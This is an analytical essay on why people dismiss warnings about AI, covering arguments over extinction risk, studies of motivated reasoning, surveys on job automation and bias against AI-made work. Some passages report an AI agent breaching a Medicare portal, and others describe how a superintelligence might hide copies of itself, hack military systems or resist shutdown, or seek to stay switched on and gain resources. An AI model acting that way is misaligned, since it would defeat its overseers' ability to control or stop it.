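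The argument is therefore easiest to defend in a narrow form. After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" was worsening mundane dangers. An experiment on newspaper readers cannot settle that claim, which concerns priorities inside the companies. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a broader claim that is harder to defend, that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" have made AI's present harms worse. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, adds that the industry imposed the story of extinction.

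The distraction argument, even if sound, is not evidence about how likely extinction is. Hardly anybody would describe concern about a one-in-five chance of extinction as a distraction, so people who use the word are assuming that the chance is small. Someone who gives the argument as their only reason for disbelieving the risk claim has dismissed that claim.

### Human failings and chances to intervene

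In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using AI to "oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Swoboda and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the argument from human frailty. Its premises are that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as carelessness, ignorance or malice, that reducing those failings would therefore reduce the danger, and that there are good reasons to reduce them anyway. The conclusion is that AI takeover scenarios deserve few resources.

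The conclusion does not follow, because finding out which failings matter most may require studying those scenarios. The premise is also doubtful. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, and Swoboda and colleagues see some merit in this. But if every possible cause of disaster counts as a human failing, the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do. The argument is still right that guarding against ordinary carelessness and misuse would prevent a lot of harm.

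The third argument in their paper is that humans will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. In a 2018 book, Pinker gave the shortest version of it, which was that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". The computer scientist Blake Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that even a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than humans at almost everything, would need people to supply its chips and electricity until someone had automated the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an attempt at extermination and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was himself warning of existential risk, mainly from malicious use.)

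Having a chance to stop something is different from stopping it. People would have to recognise the danger in time, although new abilities have often surprised the developers of AI models, who understand little of how the models work inside. Rival companies and governments would also have to cooperate. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause, none of the leading companies paused. (One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the institute. That is a reason to check the paper's choice of evidence, but anyone can check its logic.)

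Swoboda and colleagues are most pessimistic about the chances of stopping a superintelligence once it exists. It could hack into military systems or hide copies of itself, and it would expect people to try to shut it down. This conclusion depends heavily on their definition of superintelligence, which includes greatly exceeding humans at planning and persuasion. A sceptic's best reply is that no real system will have such broad powers, a position Pinker has spent much of autumn 2026 defending.

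### Pinker's case

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that such debates reward put-downs, and replied in print with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He calls most AI doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the machine that consumes human bodies to make paperclips. He first argues that these scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow into omniscience. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

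Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He says he needs no theory of intelligence beyond that, but points out that cognitive abilities tend to correlate in humans and other animals, and that the AI models best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

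This is a strong answer to the claim that intelligence is not a quantity, especially since Pinker's view of intelligence had led him to guess wrongly about GPT-4. It is a weaker answer to the point about observation, because AI has had its most spectacular successes in mathematics, the field that needs experiments least. A machine trying to take over the world would have to learn how people and institutions react, and its early mistakes might expose it. But it would start with much of what humans have written on the subject.

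Pinker also doubts that an intelligent machine would want power. In an earlier essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he endorses the idea that AI dystopias project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Natural selection made some primates domineering, but nobody has bred AI that way. However, the usual argument that AI might seek power does not assume it has a domineering character. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so it might pursue both as a means to that goal. Pinker's point is a sound objection to films in which a robot hates its makers, but it does not address this argument.

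Pinker's November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review, quotes Pinker calling such numbers "moods with decimal points". There is indeed no series of past cases from which to calculate the odds. But people who are sure the odds are negligible have no such cases either, so the objection supports uncertainty more than confidence.

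According to Robbins, Pinker also sees AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand control of these to AI. She notes that both men consider AI dangerous and in need of regulation. Pinker is a sceptic about extinction in the sense used here, since he engages with the main arguments for it at length, even if he finds some of them ridiculous.

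### Accepting the progress and doubting the speed

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a sceptical case that does not depend on AI being weak. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. It distinguishes progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, which is limited by how fast organisations and laws change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period. They think people can keep control of AI through familiar methods, such as monitoring it and limiting what it can access.

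Impressive test results therefore do not refute their view that the transition will be slow, because a hospital may take years to change its procedures however well a model does in an exam. Their view is weaker where AI speeds up AI research, because the companies doing that research can adopt their own tools at once. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic should make a reader less sure of a slow transition, though faster AI research does not by itself make hospitals change their procedures sooner.

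Williams, the philosopher who compared partisans to unpaid press secretaries, places himself among what he calls responsible AI sceptics. They doubt that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. By his account, a responsible sceptic must accept that AI has progressed rapidly, and can't call current systems stochastic parrots, deny that they can do things they already do, confidently predict that progress will stall, or assume that human abilities rest on something mysterious that no machine could copy. Williams includes Pinker and Narayanan in the group, although Pinker's forecasts of 2022 and 2023 don't fit the description well.

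One of his general reasons for doubt is that the three claims together predict the largest and fastest change in human history, and extraordinary predictions usually fail. A low prior is a reasonable starting point, but a sceptic still has to take account of new evidence, and there has been a lot of it in 2026.

Williams is sceptical of the three claims but knows of no knockdown argument against them, so sceptics have to admit that their opponents might be right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. The best sceptical arguments accept the direction of change and dispute only its speed and scale. They suggest that AI will improve more slowly and unevenly than enthusiasts expect, so readers who take them as a reason to ignore AI have misunderstood them.

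### Where the two sides part ways

Motives would be an obvious explanation if opponents in these debates mostly disputed plain facts or wanted different futures. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) looked for the sources of disagreement in episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated ones, and a third model combined their work. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

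The system labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value or a definition. It then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers and looked for premises that could not both be true. Some of these conflicts would disappear if the two speakers resolved a different one. Koçak and colleagues call the remainder root divergences, because the disagreement starts there. The table compares how common each kind of premise was with how often it was a root divergence. Definitions make up the rest.

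| Kind of premise | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of roots | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

About two thirds of the roots of disagreement about extinction were forecasts or causal claims. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expected AI to advance gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thought a single failure might be final. Values seemed to play a larger part when guests discussed AI companions, but there were too few of those conversations to be sure.

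Podcast guests are a select group that probably includes few people who flatly deny that AI can do anything impressive. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that these speakers disagree mainly because they want different things for humanity. The results do not rule out motivated reasoning, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why anyone holds their premises. A wish can affect a forecast at least as easily as it can affect a statement of fact, since nobody can check the forecast yet.

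### Which arguments need a motive to explain them

The "normal technology" view and Williams's scepticism can be explained without motivated reasoning. An informed person with no stake in the matter could hold either, and both allow for evidence that would count against them. The same is true of Pinker's claim that intelligence has limits, although his earlier forecasts give readers reason to ask how strongly he holds it.

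The argument that humans can intervene has clear weaknesses, but ordinary experience is enough to explain its appeal. People have always been able to switch off their machines, and they generalise from the machines they know, as Turing noticed in 1950. Experience also makes the argument from human frailty appealing, since human error and malice have caused most disasters with technology so far. People still make the distraction argument partly because it sounds plausible that attention is limited. Someone whose daily work concerns the victims of biased software might well find talk of extinction a waste of time, without wanting any particular claim about extinction to be true.

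A prediction that AI progress will stall is almost impossible to disprove if it has no date. Every trend ends at some point, so someone who says every year that the end is near will eventually be right. People who make this prediction may not have noticed the flaw.

The claims that AI can only parrot its training data, or cannot do some task it now does, are harder to explain in late 2026. Many people who repeat them are just out of date. But ignorance does not explain why someone who knows about the new mathematical proofs would still say, without giving a reason, that these systems only copy text. That person may have a motive, or may have settled on a view in 2021 and interpreted everything since to fit it.

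## Wishful thinking about danger and disruption

Fear is the simplest motive for dismissing a warning about AI. Suppose a mother reads an article arguing that AI could kill everyone before her children grow up. She will feel dread for years if she believes it, whatever happens, but will feel better the same evening if she decides it is nonsense. Few people can drop a belief at will, so the dread can affect what she believes only through how she handles the evidence.

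A reader who wants to dismiss AI risk may search selectively, looking up rebuttals and stopping when she finds a good one. She may set a harsher standard of proof for the risk, demanding a detailed account of how an AI would kill people while accepting a columnist's reassurance that has no detail. Or she may avoid the subject. None of this is certain to comfort her. If Kunda is right that people need a plausible case for the conclusion they want, a reader who finds only bad rebuttals may end up more frightened than before.

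### Not wanting to know

In *Mindful Economics*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016) call avoiding bad news "strategic ignorance" and failing to take in bad news that has already arrived "reality denial". Avoidance is easier to observe. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, refuse a test that is free, accurate and available anonymously. Investors check their portfolios much more often on days when the market is up. In two experiments, people received hints about how they ranked against others in intelligence or looks. Those who had come to expect a good final result would pay to see it, while those who expected a bad one would pay not to.

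Different priors cannot easily explain these cases. Someone who cares only about making good decisions has no reason to pay to avoid information, because they can always ignore it. Paying to avoid it is therefore a sign that the person expects to find the news itself upsetting.

This test is harder to apply to AI because finding out what a system can do takes time. A nurse who has never tried the latest system is probably just busy, but a columnist who writes about AI every month has less of an excuse for turning down a ten-minute demonstration.

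Memory can also protect a comfortable belief. In an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, people answered four questions from an IQ test. Two months later they saw the questions again, along with the correct answers and two new questions. Misremembering a wrong answer as right was six times as likely as the reverse. For the two new questions, 56 per cent of participants "remembered" answering correctly and 9 per cent incorrectly. This is better evidence of biased memory than Kunda had in 1990, although the participants were protecting their self-esteem and faced no danger.

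### The price of a comforting belief

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) describes optimism as a trade-off. People enjoy or dread the future in advance, so a person who expects good things is happier now. But optimists also make worse decisions, such as saving too little. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people's beliefs strike the best balance between the two over a lifetime. In their account, this process is unconscious and people do not know that their beliefs are biased.

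A toy model, much simpler than the one in their paper, shows how the balance works. Let *q* be the probability of a disaster that a person's evidence supports, and *p* the probability they come to believe. The person picks *p* to minimise

a·p + c·(p − q)²

where *a* is the discomfort of fear and *c* is the cost of error. The first term grows as the person takes the disaster more seriously, and the second grows as their belief moves away from the evidence. Setting the derivative, a + 2c(p − q), equal to zero gives

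p = q − a/(2c)

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.3 and a = 0.2. If c = 1, the person puts the probability at 0.2. If error matters half as much, so that c = 0.5, they put it at 0.1. At c = 0.25 the formula gives a negative number, so *p* is set to zero and the person believes there is no danger.

In this model, a small amount of optimism always reduces fear by more than it increases the penalty for error. With c = 1, lowering the belief from 0.30 to 0.29 reduces fear by 0.002 and adds only 0.0001 to the penalty. However, the penalty grows with the square of the distance from 0.30, so below 0.2 each further reduction adds more to the penalty than it removes in fear. Brunnermeier and Parker prove a more general version of this result, which suggests that slight wishful thinking should be common and that extreme wishful thinking should require either great fear or mistakes with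 very minor consequences.

Most commentators lose little by being wrong. An insurer who underestimates a risk loses money, but a columnist who calls the same risk absurd will probably have written many more columns before anyone can check. The columnist is therefore closer to the person with c = 0.5. Brunnermeier and Parker note that weather forecasters and the people who set published gambling odds make very accurate predictions. Both groups have a lot to lose from being wrong, and they soon find out whether they were.

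A reputation for accuracy can raise *c* for commentators too, if they make predictions with specific dates and someone checks them. But a reputation may depend on something other than accuracy. If a columnist's readers enjoy hearing that AI is a fraud, saying otherwise could hurt the columnist more than being wrong would.

People who can do nothing about the danger also lose little by misjudging it. The worried mother can't make AI safe by estimating the risk correctly, though she might vote or campaign differently. An engineer at an AI company could use a correct estimate, but may also have a salary to protect. The model can also account for exaggerated fear. If someone gains from believing in disaster, perhaps because it makes their work feel important, *a* is negative and *p* ends up above *q*.

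Bénabou and Tirole extend this kind of reasoning to groups. Suppose that everyone in an organisation ignores a danger, which makes the eventual disaster worse. The truth is then harder for each of them to face, so denial spreads. Bénabou and Tirole call this "Mutually Assured Delusion" and expect it where people share a fate and cannot easily leave, and where the disaster is rare but terrible. An AI company racing its rivals seems to fit. However, their examples come largely from investigations of known disasters, such as the loss of two space shuttles. Nobody investigates organisations that ignored similar warnings and came to no harm, so it is hard to know how often such optimism is delusion.

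### Fear in the laboratory

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested a model very like the toy one. Participants had to say which of two types of pattern was on a screen. If it was the dangerous type, they had a one-in-three chance of getting a mild electric shock or losing money within the next eight seconds. The first experiment, with 60 people, used shocks, and three others, with over a thousand people, used losses. Participants' answers did not affect whether this happened. The experimenters also kept switching which type was dangerous, so a difference in answers could not come from one type being easier to see.

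Participants identified harmless patterns correctly 78.1 per cent of the time and dangerous ones 69.8 per cent of the time. They were paid for correct answers, so seeing what they hoped to see lost them money. The gap appeared in all four experiments but ranged from about 4 percentage points to nearly 17. Engelmann and colleagues warn against using its size to predict other situations.

Ambiguity made the bias worse, as Kunda's theory would predict. In the experiment with shocks, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the others.

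Two other predictions of the model had less support. In one experiment, the possible loss was either 10 pence or £5. The larger loss made people more anxious but did not significantly increase their wishful thinking. In the first three experiments, people offered bigger rewards for accuracy took longer and said they were concentrating harder, but their wishful thinking did not decrease, even when the larger bonus was 200 times the smaller one.

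In the fourth experiment, higher rewards did reduce wishful thinking among the people who put in more effort and became more accurate. Participants saw 100 red and blue dots and had up to 40 seconds to decide which colour was more common, long enough to do some counting. So higher stakes seem to help only where people can get better evidence by trying. A commentator with a reputation at stake can test a new AI system on a few dozen problems to find out whether it works. They can't run a similar test of whether a future system would escape human control, so the risk to their reputation may do much less to curb wishful thinking about that.

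### Hopes and fears in forecasts

Psychologists who study wishful thinking in forecasts often call it *desirability bias*, and the evidence for it is mixed. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl, which found that people tend to predict the outcomes they want, as children did in a 1951 study when they expected to draw winning picture cards. But the bias did not appear when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence. Someone forced to guess between two outcomes may pick the nicer one without thinking it is more likely.

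In one experiment, Guy Mayraz randomly assigned people to be "farmers", who wanted a high price for their crop, or "bakers", who wanted a low one. Their price forecasts were biased towards what they wanted, and more so when more money was at stake. A later team tried to replicate this and found the opposite tendency. Results for football fans have been more consistent: they expect too much of their own team, even when offered up to $50 for accuracy.

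Engelmann and colleagues think the laboratory results are mixed because nearly all those experiments offered people something to hope for but nothing to fear. They tested this with another 600 people by describing the same kind of payment as either a loss or a gain. People again showed wishful thinking when the payment was described as a loss, but not when it was described as a gain, where they were if anything pessimistic.

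If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, fear of AI should distort judgement more than hope for it does. Wishful thinking would then better explain why someone dismisses a danger than why someone expects AI to cure cancer. But people in these experiments judged shapes on a screen while facing something unpleasant a few seconds away. Nobody knows whether a vague dread about the 2030s affects people the same way.

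### Is everyone an optimist?

A broader claim is that most people are unrealistically optimistic about their own future. If so, dismissing AI risk could be part of a general habit. The best-known evidence comes from a task devised by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues. People estimate their chance of experiencing an event such as card fraud, learn how common it is among people like them, and then estimate their own chance again. In most studies using this task, people revised their estimates more after better-than-expected news than after worse-than-expected news.

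*A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah, Harris and colleagues, 2016) argues that the task can make unbiased people look optimistic. This could happen because of how researchers sort good news from bad. Suppose a man thinks that 40 per cent of people get a certain illness, but that his own chance is 20 per cent because nobody in his family has had it. He then learns that the true average is 30 per cent. The usual method counts this as bad news because the average is higher than his estimate of his own risk. But he has learned that the illness is rarer than he thought, so under Bayes' rule he should lower that estimate to about 14 per cent. If he does, he will seem to be rejecting bad news.

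The critics also predicted, for similar statistical reasons, that unbiased people would seem pessimistic about rare pleasant events. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* explains that Shah and colleagues found this in a series of experiments. In reply, *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) reported that the optimistic pattern persisted in three tests and appeared for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

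Neutral events should show whether wishes cause the lopsided updating, because nobody has a wish about them. *Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reported the same lopsided updating for neutral events, which would mean that wishes have nothing to do with it. Garrett and Sharot (2023) then ran their own version, described in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*. A hundred people judged how likely events were, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and they responded equally to figures that were higher or lower than they had expected.

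Garrett and Sharot also reanalysed the critics' data, pooling 500 participants. One of four further methods of analysis found a statistically significant asymmetry, and the other three narrowly missed the usual threshold, so this reanalysis supports their view less strongly than their new experiment does. Both teams have defended their positions for years, and Discover's suggestion that they design a study together still seems sensible.

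A similar weakness affects an older kind of evidence, the finding that most people say they are less likely than average to suffer some misfortune. Suppose 5 people in 100 will get a disease and all 100 already know whether they will. If they compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3, the 95 healthy people might answer −1 and the other 5 might answer +3. The mean is −0.8, which looks like collective optimism even though everyone is right. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn identified this problem with rare events. The 2017 paper *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports experiments designed to avoid it. In four of them, people did not rate a bad outcome as less likely for themselves than for someone else.

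The assumption that everyone is an optimist is therefore not a sound reason to conclude that people underestimate the dangers of AI. The pattern experiments are better evidence for wishful thinking, because the experimenters knew the right answer on every trial and assigned the threat themselves.

People might also be slow to accept alarming news about AI because they underreact to news in general. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compared people's revisions with those that Bayes' rule requires and found widespread "conservatism", meaning that people changed their minds too little. Someone with this general tendency would underreact to alarming news about AI even if it didn't frighten them.

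### Telling people when their jobs will go

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people become more worried about AI when they read that it will arrive soon. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to make it possible to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and another by 2060. The fourth group read no forecast.

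All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for the policies, although psychologists often assume that a threat feels more real when it is closer. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that read a forecast, taken together, were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that read none, but did not differ in their policy views.

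UC Merced's longer account, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that people who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, but not by enough to change their outlook much. It also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. That conflicts with its later statement that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, and with the abstract, which is the more reliable source.

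Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", and wishful thinking could be the cause. A nearer threat is more frightening, so in the toy model *a* is larger and belief is further from the evidence. The 2060 forecast would be easier to accept because many respondents will have retired by then.

Menon and Zhang suggest a different explanation, that the distant forecast may have seemed more credible. Someone who read in March 2024 that AI could replace nurses by 2026 might reasonably have thought this absurd. The forecast would then have given them almost no information, and so no reason to worry more.

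Some evidence counts against this explanation. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that US adults in a representative 2023 survey typically expected human-level AI within about five years. The 2030 forecast would not have seemed ridiculous to someone with that expectation, yet it did not significantly raise worry either.

But people can expect powerful AI soon without expecting it to take over most work soon. In *The AI expectations gap*, a survey published by the AI company Anthropic (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 39 per cent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5 per cent of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by then, compared with over half of Anthropic's staff. Respondents in 2024 may similarly have found it plausible that human-level AI would arrive by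 2030 but implausible that teachers and nurses would be replaced by then.

The public also expects slower progress than experts do in areas where few people have a personal reason to fear it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Most people do not write software for a living, so the public's later date is more likely due to unfamiliarity with recent progress than to fear.

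Incredulity therefore remains a plausible explanation for the weak response to the 2026 forecast, and a less convincing one for 2030. The experiment can't settle this because Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts. Even if they had, people might have called a forecast incredible because it frightened them. A better test would add a pleasant forecast with the same dates, such as AI curing most cancers by 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who doubted the cure and the job losses equally at the near dates would probably be judging the dates. Wishful thinking would be more likely if they believed the cure but doubted the job losses, provided they had thought the two about equally plausible beforehand.

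More ordinary explanations are also possible. By March 2024, Americans had been reading about ChatGPT for over a year, so they may have learned little from one more paragraph about unnamed experts. People's policy views depend on many things besides worry, including whether they like the proposed remedy.

People who doubted the 2026 forecast were also right, whatever their reasons. The year is nearly over, and AI has not replaced most teachers, nurses or legal clerks.

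People may still be too ready to assume that AI won't harm them personally. *Substance or Spectacle?* analyses Pew survey data in which nearly three in four workers were concerned about what AI would do to workers generally, but only about one in three of those were concerned for themselves. This isn't necessarily irrational, since a technology can ruin some occupations and spare most. Heavy users of AI were no more worried than light users about workers in general, but those who were worried were more likely to worry for themselves too. Experience with AI may have made the threat more concrete to them, or they may have been doing the kinds of work that AI does best.

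American opinion has changed since the experiment. In the US, 27 per cent of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and concern is rising among young adults (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). These changes don't rule out wishful thinking in 2024. In the toy model, stronger evidence raises a frightened person's belief as much as anyone else's, so a population could become more worried each year and still be less worried than the evidence warrants.

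## The wish to keep humans special

A person can have a motive to deny what AI can do even if AI never threatens their safety or income. Suppose a retired poet reads a machine-written sonnet that moves her. For sixty years she has believed that only someone who has loved and grieved can write a good poem, and that this is a large part of what makes people special. Turing suspected that many of his opponents felt similarly.

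Psychologists have studied two responses to this kind of threat. The poet could decide that writing sonnets was never what made people special, and that loving and grieving matter more. Or she could decide that the machine's sonnet is bad. The first response changes her view of what matters about humans, but she can still accept any claim about what AI can do. Only the second could lead her to dismiss AI, because it involves denying the machine's competence.

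### Redefining what matters

In 2023 Santoro and Monin published five studies of the first response, with 5,111 participants in all. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 human attributes. People rated humans higher on all 20. The gap was small for ten "shared" attributes, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and large for ten "distinctive" ones, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love.

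About 800 other people then read an article, half of them "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half a piece about the remarkable attributes of trees (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees. Later studies tested whether participants were just guessing what the researchers wanted, and found that a brief mention of advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

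Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes humans share with AI, but people who had just read about AI's progress considered logic as essential to being human as those who had not. This differs from the older "AI effect", in which people discount an ability once machines have it.

The effect also doesn't require anyone to feel threatened. People often describe a thing by what sets it apart from whatever they have just been thinking about. Someone who has been reading about motorcycles may say that pedals are essential to a bicycle, without feeling protective of bicycles. Participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, so their reactions may not be typical of people who now use such systems every day.

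Other research suggests that contact with AI can have the opposite effect. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people about the abilities to act and to feel before and after they saw a language model's responses. Afterwards, participants rated their own abilities more highly but thought these abilities less unique to humans. Both findings can be true, since someone can consider humour essential to being human and also think that machines have it. But someone determined to keep humans special would be unlikely to start seeing the ability to feel as less unique to humans.

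*AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when automated agents had social and emotional skills, people credited them with a humanlike mind and then judged human employees to be less human. The effect weakened when the agents also had abilities that no human could have, apparently because people then contrasted the agents with humans instead of seeing them as similar. So people don't always defend human uniqueness when a machine seems humanlike.

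### Seeing AI as a rival

In *Defending Human Identity*, Wang (2026), a researcher at the National University of Singapore, presented ten studies on zero-sum beliefs about AI, meaning the belief that whatever AI gains, humans lose. The presentation took place at a psychology convention in Barcelona in May 2026. Wang reports that these beliefs make AI seem a greater threat to human identity, which triggers "competence denial" (presumably rating AI as less able than it is) and "identification refusal" (presumably refusing to see it as anything like oneself). The effect was stronger when AI was superior to humans and on tasks that humans and AI share, and weaker when the task was dangerous.

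Only a two-sentence abstract of this work is public. It omits the sample sizes, effect sizes and question wording, so outsiders cannot tell how Wang measured competence denial. If all participants saw the same proof of an AI outperforming people, and those led to see AI as a rival then rated its ability lower, that would be strong evidence of motivated reasoning. If those participants only said that they would rather not use the AI, they might have been avoiding it because they knew how good it was.

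A zero-sum belief can also be correct. *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, by Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis, examines whether people think machines gain autonomy at the expense of human autonomy. The owner of a self-driving car does give up some control to it, and may dislike the car for that reason while admitting it drives well.

### The same work under another name

Experiments on the label penalty are much better documented. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version of thirty of these, then showed pairs of versions to 556 people and asked which better matched the intended style. One group saw no authors' names, another saw the correct names, and a third saw swapped names, so GPT-4's version appeared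 under Queneau's name.

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) used the same three conditions for more practical kinds of writing. Online workers made 16,200 judgements, choosing the more readable of two paragraphs, the clearer and more relevant of two news summaries, or the more persuasive of two arguments. A human had written one text in each pair, and an AI model had written the other.

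The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the text AI had actually written. Haverals and Martin also gave their task to 13 AI models.

| Evaluators and task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| People, readability (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
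| People, summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| People, persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI's text in every task. Swapping the labels changed their choices by 13.7 percentage points in the literary experiment and by 32 to 37 points in the others. People could not have relied much on their ability to recognise AI writing. When Zhu and colleagues asked raters to guess which unlabelled text a human had written, the raters were wrong 43 to 50 per cent of the time.

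A small bias can produce differences this large, because people had to choose one text or the other. Suppose a reader would give the human's paragraph 70 points out of 100 and the AI's 71. If the AI label lowers a text's score by two points, she switches to the human's paragraph. When the two texts in most pairs are about equally good, a slight preference for human writing will decide many of the choices.

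The literary labels also named either a celebrated author, Queneau, or a program, so some participants may have been deferring to him. When Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", the bias was about as large, but they used these labels only with AI models. Some people may also have used the labels to save effort. Participants took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 seconds with them.

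Ratings of single works give a better idea of the size of the penalty. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported that disclosing AI's role made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories, but lowered ratings of emotional poems written in the first person. The same team then ran a much larger series of 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. This time the penalty was consistent, averaging 6.2 per cent according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

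In most of these experiments, participants read a poem or story by ChatGPT and were told that either AI or a person had written it. To check whether the penalty was limited to mediocre writing, the team also used five stories that had won a human writing competition. Participants marked these down about as much when they believed a person had written them with AI's help as when they believed AI alone had written them. The penalty persisted from March 2023 to June 2024 and did not consistently depend on participants' demographics or familiarity with AI.

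The pattern is similar for paintings and other images. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The penalty for AI art was small for sensory reactions (6 studies) and for emotion and valuation (27 studies), and moderate for knowledge and meaning (26 studies). It varied with the style of the art, the source of the images, the "situatedness" of the encounter with the work, and viewers' age, which the paper presents as a sign of a generational shift. Results still differed so much between studies after accounting for these factors that the paper casts doubt on whether the bias is a general feature of how people see AI art.

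### When a lower rating is not a mistake

Someone who rates a story lower on learning that AI wrote it may value human effort or authorship, and may still agree that every sentence is as well written as before. Similarly, a father may treasure his daughter's drawing and care nothing for an identical one by a stranger because he values where hers came from, without believing anything false about either drawing.

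What researchers ask therefore matters a great deal. "How much do you like this?" has no wrong answer, and "How creative is this?" may be partly a question about the author, since many people would say that creativity requires intention. Questions about readability or the information in a summary concern only the text. The meta-analysis fits this distinction fairly well, because the penalty was largest for knowledge and meaning, where it is most natural to care who made a picture and why. The small sensory penalty is harder to explain as respect for authorship, though it rests on only six studies.

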